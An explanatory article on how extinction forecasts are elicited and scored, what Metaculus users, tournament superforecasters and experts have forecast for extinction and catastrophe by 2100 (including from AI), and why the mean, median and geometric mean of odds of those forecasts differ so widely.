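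If the organisers want about 40 scored forecasts and a *k* of ten, they should give the market a 1/(40 + 10), or 2%, chance of ending after each forecast. Every forecaster then has about an 18% chance of being among the final ten, but none knows whether they are.

Ten may be far too few. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the distortion, meaning the gap between what a forecaster believes and what they expect the last forecast to be, is at most

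¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ

where η is the smallest probability that any clue can have, and δ measures how informative each person's clues are. Suppose each forecaster privately sees one clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The formula then guarantees a distortion below one percentage point if there are 45 later forecasters. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, it takes about 460. Fewer might be enough in practice, since this is an upper limit. But private clues about extinction are probably even weaker than that.

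If *k* is large enough and forecasters rationally maximise their expected payment, honesty is an equilibrium under two main assumptions. The first is a common prior, which means that everybody would give the same probability if they had seen the same evidence. The second is that the forecasters' clues are independent once the true answer is fixed, so one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions to guarantee honest trading, but they eventually pay out on the real outcome, so traders lose money on a shared mistake.

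Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction. Caplan and Yudkowsky disagree about AI mainly because they interpret the same public arguments differently, and neither is likely to be withholding decisive evidence. Many forecasters have also read the same few books and reports, so the 50th person in the queue may repeat the errors of the first 49 with more confidence.

Dishonest equilibria are possible too. If everyone copies the previous forecast, they all earn zero, so they would do better to be honest together. But they could earn as much as honest forecasters if they all reversed their answers, saying 99% when they believe 1%. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is implausible, and it probably is, because strangers would have no way to agree on it.

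Lehmann objects more generally that a market settled by its own closing price is "a bubble without a fundamental value". Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposed a simpler market of this kind in 2020, argued that people would converge on the truth anyway, because most of them prefer to be honest and no other strategy stands out. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest putting trusted people in the final *k* places, which would give everyone before them a reason to be honest. This would work, but the organiser would need *k* people who will tell the truth for a flat fee, and could ask them for their forecasts directly instead of running a market.

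To test the simpler market, Ahlstrom-Vij had participants watch balls drawn from an urn and trade on the share that were black. Prices were as accurate as in an ordinary market, but many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed that the two markets paid differently. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues found that self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions even the ordinary market was hardly better than guessing. Lehmann's 2025 review lists no experiment on the exact design of Srinivasan and colleagues, who call for one.

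### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring discourages people from stating minority views. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is meant to make such views profitable. Participants answer a question and also predict what percentage of the others will choose each answer. The formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and pays separately for accurate predictions.

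Suppose a researcher asks whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. On average, the group predicts that 20% will say Yes, but 30% do. A Yes answer scores ln(30/20), or +0.41, and a No answer scores ln(70/80), or −0.13, although No was far more popular. The scoring assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so someone who believes Yes will expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

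This logic again requires a common prior. It also requires a large group and a fixed list of answers, so a researcher can't use the original version to ask for an exact probability. When Zhou and colleagues applied the serum to long-term energy prices in 2019, predictions that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by at least 51%, would have earned high scores, but a prediction in between would have earned a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the assumptions did not hold.

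In most experiments on the serum, researchers don't explain the formula and only tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It often works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who answered a hypothetical question said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity. Those who were told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%, close to the 44% people gave when the donations were real. Telling people this might have worked just as well with no formula behind it. But honest answers earn the most only if everyone else is honest and the formula's assumptions hold, and participants who discover this may stop trusting researchers.

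Peer prediction, an earlier relative of reciprocal scoring, uses a known prior to work out what each answer implies about other people's answers. Lehmann gives an example in which 20% of the papers sent to a journal are good. A reviewer likes 40% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should conclude that it has a 50% chance of being good and that the next reviewer has a 25% chance of liking it. A reviewer who dislikes the paper should put the next reviewer's chance of liking it at about 14%. The journal can therefore reward reviewers for predicting each other's opinions, and infer from each prediction whether the reviewer liked the paper.

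Reviewers could also agree to reject everything and earn at least as much. Gao and colleagues observed something similar in 2014, when they had people play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The players quickly switched to false reports that paid better, while people on a flat fee were more truthful. Switching was unusually easy because players could see the possible earnings and learn from repetition. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Even so, the result is a problem for any scheme that pays for agreement.

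### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments suggest that payments for agreement can help when a good answer takes work. In a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants had to identify which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the correct one. For each extra unpaid task they did, they could draw a marble as a clue. People who bet on the real answer did the most extra tasks, people who bet on what others would choose did fewer, and people on a flat fee did the fewest. People with more clues were more accurate. Unlike most researchers in this field, Baillon and colleagues explained the payments in full. In another of Baillon's studies, a closely related scheme had no effect on honesty.

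Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of unlikely events, which are closer to extinction. They used a proxy scoring rule, which scores each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues had found in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) that this method compares well with ordinary scoring when there are few questions. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring in the 2025 study made forecasts of unlikely events significantly more accurate than no scoring did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. This suggests that rewarding agreement can be useful even at low probabilities, at least for events that researchers can check.

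Lehmann nevertheless concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these schemes yet. He also argues that researchers should compare them with simply asking people, because that is the real alternative when nobody can check the answer, and it usually works fairly well.

The newest test used language models instead of people. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored models' forecasts against a combination of other models' forecasts. These instant scores correlated strongly with the Brier scores the models earned once the outcomes were known, and they predicted a model's later performance almost as well as Brier scores did.

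The results depended on how the forecasts were combined. Simple means and medians could perform poorly. A better method was to convert each probability to the logarithm of its odds, average these, and then push the result further from 50%. For example, forecasts of 1%, 2% and 10% have a median of 2%. Averaging their log odds gives 2.8%, and multiplying that average by 1.5 lowers the probability to about 0.5%. Organisers who used this target for extinction would reward people for a forecast below all three originals. They could check whether the adjustment improved accuracy only on questions with outcomes. They would have to choose the extinction target without that check, and forecasters who wanted the prize would follow their choice.

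## What have forecasters answered?

In the largest efforts to forecast human extinction by 2100, Metaculus users and superforecasters put the probability at about 1%, while experts on particular dangers put it at about 6%. None of them could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so these figures depend on their good faith. Forecasters give much higher probabilities for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the most recent large survey asked only about that kind of catastrophe.

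### Metaculus since 2017

The median answer to jzima's question about extinction by 2100 was 1% in March 2021 and 2% in March 2024. At some point after July 2023, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* recorded a median of 0.3%. The median was 1% in January 2025, with 1,285 forecasters, and still 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800. The highest of these medians is only 1.7 percentage points above the lowest, but almost seven times as large.

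Individual answers vary far more. In January 2025, the middle half of the forecasts on jzima's Metaculus question ranged from 0.1% to 8%, with recent forecasts counting for more. So roughly a quarter were at or very near 0.1%, the lowest number the site accepts, and another quarter were at 8% or above.

Metaculus users think disasters that leave survivors are much more likely than extinction. In late 2025, 413 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. The forecast had been 30% in summer 2022 and 38% a year later, according to *The Extinction Tournament*. Forty-four forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million this century.

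Metaculus also has a question on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. In late 2025, the median forecast was 2%, from 76 forecasters. This is higher than the 1% for extinction from any cause, but different people answered the two questions, and only the AI question would resolve yes if a few thousand people survived.

### The Ragnarök questions

A Metaculus user created the Ragnarök series in October 2018 to compare dangers by cause. Forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe that reduces the population by at least 10% within five years. They then estimate the chance that a particular cause, such as nuclear war, would be responsible, and the chance that a catastrophe of that kind would lead to near extinction. Multiplying the three numbers gives the chance of near extinction from that cause.

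On 24 September 2023, the series put the chance of near extinction by 2100 at 3.39% from AI, 0.07% from biotechnology, 0.06% from nuclear war and 0.01% from nanotechnology. It put other risks at 0.13% and climate change at practically zero, and gave no figure for natural pandemics. The total is about 3.7%, with more than nine-tenths of it from AI.

AI dominates the forecasts of near extinction because forecasters expected an AI catastrophe to be unusually deadly. They thought AI was only about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe (6.16% compared with 2.86%). But their answers imply that an AI catastrophe would have a 55% chance of leading to near extinction, compared with 2% for a nuclear catastrophe.

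These values are more than three years old, and they were already changing quickly. In June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the figure for near extinction from AI was 1.56%, less than half its later value. Over the 15 months from that June, the estimated chance of a nuclear catastrophe rose from 1.87% to 2.86%, while that of a biotechnology catastrophe fell from 2.21% to 1.52%.

The Ragnarök figures aren't directly comparable with the 1% for extinction. Near extinction is a looser condition, so it should be more likely. Metaculus also calculated the Ragnarök figures differently, giving more weight to users with better records on earlier questions.

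### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, an economist who led it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, described its design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of long-term dangers but found none, only scattered work that consisted mostly of personal estimates, such as those of the philosopher Toby Ord, and definitions of AI risk that ranged from public annoyance to human extinction. The organisers spent about six months writing precise definitions, some of them three pages long.

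The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, although one of its earlier posts gives the two numbers the other way round. They forecast in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts privately, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their answers.
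3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which continued the discussion.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and could revise its answers once more.

Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions on subjects such as AI progress. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words.

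The organisers gave cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. They also set aside money from the research grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts, using a proper scoring rule. For extinction, participants gave their own belief and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. The organisers rewarded only the two predictions, and the published headline figures are the unrewarded beliefs. Karger said they collected these beliefs mainly because earlier studies had simply asked experts what they thought.

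About 500 people applied, and research assistants used their publications and work history to judge who counted as an expert. Karger called the result a convenience sample of experts willing to spend four months on such a project. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The expert median might therefore have been lower if the organisers could have recruited specialists at random.

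### What the participants said about extinction

The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts.

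The two groups disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. For nuclear war, the median superforecaster gave 0.074% and the median nuclear expert gave 0.55%. Superforecasters gave 0.01% for engineered pathogens. For natural causes such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%.

Karger took this last result as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every small probability. Forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids using a long record of impacts, whereas AI has never come close to killing everyone. *The Extinction Tournament* makes a similar observation about the shorter-term questions. Both groups gave similar answers about climate warming and declarations of health emergencies, where they could extend past trends, but disagreed about unprecedented events.

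Superforecasters' 1% and experts' 6% differ partly because the groups disagreed about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 11% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Medians can't always be combined this way, so these figures only roughly indicate what people believed. Still, the medians suggest that experts considered a catastrophe about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and almost three times as likely to cause extinction if it happened.

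The median forecast for the probability of an AI catastrophe was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The two groups' forecasts imply fairly similar chances that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. They therefore disagree about extinction from AI mostly because they disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

The experts' median date for the arrival of advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. Both groups expected it well before the end of the century, so their disagreement about extinction doesn't come mainly from timing. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. That was a third of the AI experts' unconditional forecast. The groups differed much more about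 AI's effects on the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

Forecasters who were more worried about AI were also, on average, more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggested that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient. He added that AI could itself increase the danger from weapons and pathogens, in which case it would make sense for the forecasts to be related.

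Tournament participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. But people with typical views may simply find it easier to guess what others think.

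### Asking the public in two ways

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific. Their median forecasts were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

He and his colleagues then showed people the probabilities of eight or ten rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median for extinction fell from 5% to one in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million. The new version also asked for odds instead of percentages, so the examples may not explain the whole change.

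The lower answers may not be more accurate, even though the people who gave them could compare extinction with other rare events. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest number on offer. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a particular probability in mind. By September 2024, the researchers had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to thinking about probabilities. A reader of the institute's announcement replied that even a much smaller effect could lower the estimates a thousandfold or more.

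### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped discussion would lead the two groups to agree, but it mostly didn't. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

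Even this movement is hard to interpret. It is statistically significant only if we assume that people's forecasts were independent, but teammates had been discussing them for months. Karger also thought that news about AI safety might have reassured the experts. And 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end, so a change in the median may partly reflect who remained.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, rather than patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not unusual. They also overestimated how worried other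 participants were.

Another possible explanation for the pattern in the forecasts is that some participants expect the danger to come from AI systems that don't exist yet. Someone who expects this should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extreme ones for 2100. The misjudgement of other people's views is better evidence of a bias, because researchers could check it. But it concerns only the most worried participants, and doesn't explain why the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts.

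The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the main disagreements. In his account, which *The Extinction Tournament* quotes, many superforecasters suspected that progress in AI was mostly hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did make progress with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality, by pointing them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work.

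Other participants described a slow exchange of written comments between mostly anonymous usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls to explore the disagreements properly. Karger saw experts cite Ord's estimates and superforecasters dismiss them as one philosopher's opinion, after which neither side made progress. He also saw some good exchanges in which people noticed they had overlooked an important fact and changed their forecasts.

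A follow-up project tested whether a longer and more focused discussion would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader category than extinction. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

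Lack of time or attention therefore probably does not explain the whole disagreement. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might bring them closer together. Karger reported that the most useful short-term question they found would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point.

The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. So much of the disagreement about this century seems to be about how soon AI will become dangerous.

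### Catastrophe forecasts from 2026

The institute has since started a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), introduced in a paper of the same name (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, and also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

LEAP's ninth survey, or wave, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main global-risk questions were about catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament, so the resulting figures are not forecasts of extinction.

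The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

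These answers don't give a single overall probability, since that also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepted both medians, thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6%.

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The institute also calculated how much of the total risk each person attributed to AI, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Experts who attributed a high share to AI argued that it was becoming involved in every other kind of catastrophe. Those who attributed a lower share thought that other dangers remained substantial on their own.

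Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The institute's summary gives superforecasters' medians for smaller disasters, but not for catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for catastrophe and extinction. It would be unsafe to guess the missing catastrophe forecasts from either result.

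The next wave covered possible benefits, such as longer lives and greater wealth, and did not update these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes those benefits.

### Extinction and catastrophe compared

The table lists forecasts for 2100. The Ragnarök figures are weighted by forecasters' track records, and the others are medians. The tournament experts' AI figures come only from AI specialists.

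| Outcome | Forecasters and date | Any cause | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction or near extinction** | | | |
| No humans left | Metaculus, October 2025 (about 1,800 people) | 1% | – |
| Fewer than 5,000 left | Metaculus, late 2025 (76 people) | – | 2% |
| Fewer than 5,000 left | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (89 people) | 1% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 left | Tournament experts, 2022 (80 people) | 6% | 3% |
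| Population falls by at least 95% | Ragnarök questions, September 2023 | 3.7% (sum of causes) | 3.39% |
| **Catastrophe** | | | |
| Population falls by at least 10% | Metaculus, late 2025 (413 people) | 33% | – |
| Population falls by at least 10% | Ragnarök questions, September 2023 | – | 6.16% |
| More than 10% die | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (89 people) | 9% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% die | Tournament experts, 2022 (80 people) | 20% | 12% |
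| More than 10% die, slow AI progress | LEAP experts, 2026 (panel of 339) | – | 2% |
| More than 10% die, rapid AI progress | LEAP experts, 2026 (panel of 339) | 15% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a higher chance of an AI catastrophe than the LEAP experts did four years later, even for the rapid scenario. The institute recruited the two groups separately, and the 2022 experts included many people with links to effective altruism, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that a few tournament forecasters reconsidered their own answers in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and mostly left them unchanged.

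## Why is the mean forecast so much higher than the median?

Most people who forecast extinction answer close to 1%, but a minority answer 20%, 50% or more, which raises the mean without moving the median. In January 2025, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1% among the 44 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* In October 2024, the median was also 1.0% and the mean was 13.2% among the 70 people who had answered will_aldred's question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

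Both medians were slightly higher in late 2025. The AI question, written by the user lbiii (2024), had a median of 2% from 76 forecasters, and the five-year question had a median of 1.8% from 142.

A mean above the median is almost unavoidable when the median is so low, because there is far more room for forecasts above it than below it. If half of a crowd says 1% and the rest say zero, the mean is 0.5%, which is about as low as it can be with a median of 1%. If the rest say 100% instead, the mean is about 50%.

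The ratio of the mean to the median is smaller when the median is further from zero. A survey in February 2026 asked people in the existential-risk community to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published responses had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The means also exceed the medians in a large survey of AI researchers.

### An invented crowd of 44

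The following crowd is invented, but it fits the January 2025 figures for the AI question. Suppose 28 people say 1%, eight say 20% and eight say 81.5%. If they line up from lowest to highest, the 22nd and 23rd people both say 1%, so the median is 1%. The mean is

(28 × 1 + 8 × 20 + 8 × 81.5) / 44 = 840 / 44 = 19.1%

The eight people at the top contribute 652 of the 840 points, while the 28 people at the bottom contribute 28.

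Another way to combine forecasts is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 1% becomes 1/99, 20% becomes 1/4 and 81.5% becomes about 4.41. The geometric mean is the 44th root of all 44 odds multiplied together. It is easier to average their natural logarithms:

(28 × −4.595 + 8 × −1.386 + 8 × 1.483) / 44 = −2.907

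Undoing the logarithm gives odds of 0.0547, which is a probability of 0.0547 / 1.0547, or 5.2%.

The table shows how the three summaries respond when some of these people change their answers or others join them.

| Change to the crowd | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5.2% | 19.1% |
| The eight people at 81.5% say 30% instead | 1% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| Three more people join and say 99% | 1% | 8.1% | 24.2% |
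| 23 of the 28 people at 1% say 0.1% instead | 0.1% | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| One of the 28 says one in a trillion instead | 1% | 3.1% | 19.1% |

The median depends on how many answers are above or below it, but not on how far away they are. The mean depends heavily on the high answers and barely changes whether a low answer is 1% or one in a trillion. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low answers, and a single extremely low answer can cut it by two-fifths.

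### What each summary assumes

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, describes a situation in which the mean is exactly right. One of several experts has considered all the evidence and gives a reliable probability, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell who the reliable expert is. Anyone who thinks each of the 44 people is equally likely to be that expert should put the probability at 19.1%, the mean.

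The mean also keeps forecasts for different causes consistent with the total. Suppose three people agree that the chance of extinction is 12% but disagree about the cause. The first gives 10% to AI and 1% each to nuclear war and a pandemic. The second gives the 10% to nuclear war and the third gives it to a pandemic, with 1% for each of the other causes. The median for every cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each cause gives a total of 6.6%. The means are 4% each and add up to 12%.

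The case for the geometric mean is that a confident answer may come from somebody who knows more. A reader of the essay simulated forecasters who follow the same stream of evidence but stop at different times, without knowing how much of it they have seen. In this simulation, averaging the logarithms of the odds did better than averaging the probabilities. The forecasters who followed the evidence longest tended to have the most extreme forecasts, and averaging the logarithms gives those forecasts more influence.

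Another reader imagined nine people saying a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth saying one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. But someone else described a case with the same ten numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people are asked how likely you are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and answer one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the COVID virus contains it, and answers one in ten.

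So we can't tell from the numbers alone which summary is best. In the invented crowd, the eight people at 81.5% might resemble the person who misunderstands lotteries or the person who looked up the virus. In the tournament, most of the disagreement about AI remained after months of argument. This gives some support to the mean, because the forecasters seem to have incompatible pictures of the future, and perhaps only one is roughly right. But many of them had already heard the opposing arguments, and their forecasts may already allow for being wrong.

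People also disagree about what an extremely low answer means. A careful forecaster who says one in a billion may have very strong evidence. But scientists sometimes calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it as their own belief, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. A geometric mean gives the low answer enormous influence in both cases.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) converted 157 participants' forecasts for 2100 into annual risks. The median was 0.029% a year, or about 2.2% by 2100. The mean was 0.165% a year, almost six times the median, but the geometric mean of odds was only 0.014%, about half the median.

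This happened because the low answers differed from the median by a larger factor than the high answers did. The 95th percentile was about 30 times the median, while the 5th percentile was more than 2,000 times smaller than the median. Metaculus doesn't accept answers below 0.1%, so if the median there is 1%, an answer can be at most ten times smaller.

Five tournament participants, all superforecasters, gave extinction a probability of exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Grilo left the zeros out because nobody can be infinitely confident, though he supposed they meant the risk was astronomically low. Replacing each zero instead with the lowest nonzero answer, about one in 100 billion by 2100, would roughly halve the geometric mean and lower the mean by only about 3%.

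All three summaries fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer may lie outside that range. Suppose everybody would put a risk at 10% without special evidence, and two people who make separate discoveries each raise their estimate to 25%. Each discovery has tripled the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. Someone who learned both should multiply the original odds by nine, which gives 50%, even though both forecasts were 25%. Forecasters of extinction mostly share the same public evidence, so it would be risky to push their average upwards like this.

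### Accuracy on questions that resolve

The geometric mean of odds has a modest advantage on ordinary questions. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared ways to combine forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the mean, although some more complicated methods did better.

A later comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and gave more weight to recent forecasts. The table shows the average penalty for each method, so lower is better.

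| Method | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The methods ranked in the same order on a newer set of 330 questions, but the median nearly matched the geometric mean (log penalties of 0.294 and 0.290). Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of method. On the 847 questions, even the mean did better with this weighting than the geometric mean did without it.

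On the tournament's shorter-term questions, the median forecast was also more accurate than individuals' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This is a good reason to combine forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the median is better than the mean.

These results may not carry over to extinction. The questions in such tests are usually about events within a year or so, and forecasters know they will be scored whatever happens. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), for example, uses questions about world events from a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Between 17 and 34 superforecasters answered each question, and they knew the Brier score would measure their accuracy.

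When answers range from 10% to 90%, the mean and the geometric mean usually differ by less than three percentage points, so a test on such questions is weak evidence about cases where they differ by a factor of four.

Another problem is that many of the tournament's resolved questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on those questions the lowest forecast always gets the best score. If the event in the invented crowd's question didn't happen, the Brier score would be 0.0001 for the median, 0.003 for the geometric mean and 0.036 for the mean. The median would score best even if the true chance had been 19%. To find out which summary is best for rare events, researchers need enough questions that some of the events occur.

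A method can also make little apparent difference on ordinary questions but greatly change the forecast for a rare event. Some researchers "extremize" a combined forecast by raising its odds to a power, which pushes it further from 50%. On the 847 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 lowered the geometric mean's Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and made the log penalty worse. The same adjustment would lower the invented crowd's forecast from 5.2% to 0.07%.

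The two combined forecasts that Metaculus once published for each question are a real example of this problem. One was the community prediction. The other, which Metaculus retired in November 2024, gave more weight to users with better records and adjusted their answers. Metaculus reports that the two were almost equally accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, with Brier scores of 0.108 and 0.107. But when *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* added up the Ragnarök forecasts of near extinction by 2100, the community prediction gave 12.16%, more than three times the retired method's 3.66%.

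### Jokes, token answers and new arrivals

A few insincere answers could produce the whole gap between the mean and the median. If 36 of the 44 people who answered the AI question had said 1% and the other eight had said 99% as a joke, the mean would be 18.8%, very close to the actual mean. On the five-year question, about nine joke answers out of 70 would be enough. A reader can't tell from either mean whether the high answers came from people convinced that AI will kill everyone or from people who were joking.

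Jokes probably don't explain the whole gap. Someone who enters 99% gets a Baseline score of about −564 if humanity survives, so anyone who gives a very high answer is ignoring the points. The tournament also required participants to explain their forecasts, yet its mean was still far above its median, and one forecast in 20 was 49% or higher.

Even a tournament can include careless answers, though. One participant complained that some people gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Someone else gave a number below 100 when asked how many humans will ever live in the future.

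Token answers at the minimum affect the median more than the mean. On jzima's question about extinction by 2100, roughly a quarter of the weighted forecasts were at or near 0.1% in January 2025. If all of these were insincere and Metaculus removed them, the new median would be the answer that had been five-eighths of the way up the original list, somewhere between the old median of 1% and the old 75th percentile of 8%. If the people at 0.1% were sincere, removing their answers would make the forecast worse.

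The lowest answer a site allows can also affect these averages. In 2021, Metaculus's data recorded the spread of forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so the median of 1% that March was the lowest the data could show. A minimum of 0.1% adds at most 0.1 points to the mean, and doesn't affect the median unless about half the crowd believes something lower. But it can greatly raise the geometric mean. If 14 of the 28 cautious people in the invented crowd believed the chance was one in a million, the geometric mean would be 0.3%. If the site made them enter 0.1% instead, it would be 2.6%.

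The calculations for the invented crowd give everyone equal weight, but the community prediction does not. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight of

e^√*n*

In a crowd of 44, the newest eight forecasts have about 53% of the weight. If those eight came from the people who forecast 81.5%, the community prediction would be 81.5% instead of 1%.

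Larger crowds are vulnerable too. With 1,800 active forecasts, the newest 57 have half the total weight. If a popular article sent another 60 people to the question and they all entered 50%, the community prediction would jump to 50%, while an unweighted mean would rise by less than two points. Metaculus designed the weighting to respond to large changes of opinion while remaining fairly insensitive to outliers. It protects the forecast from a few scattered extreme answers, but not from a group that arrives together. A sudden change in an election forecast may reflect real news, but on a question about 2100 it may only mean that a different kind of person has started answering.

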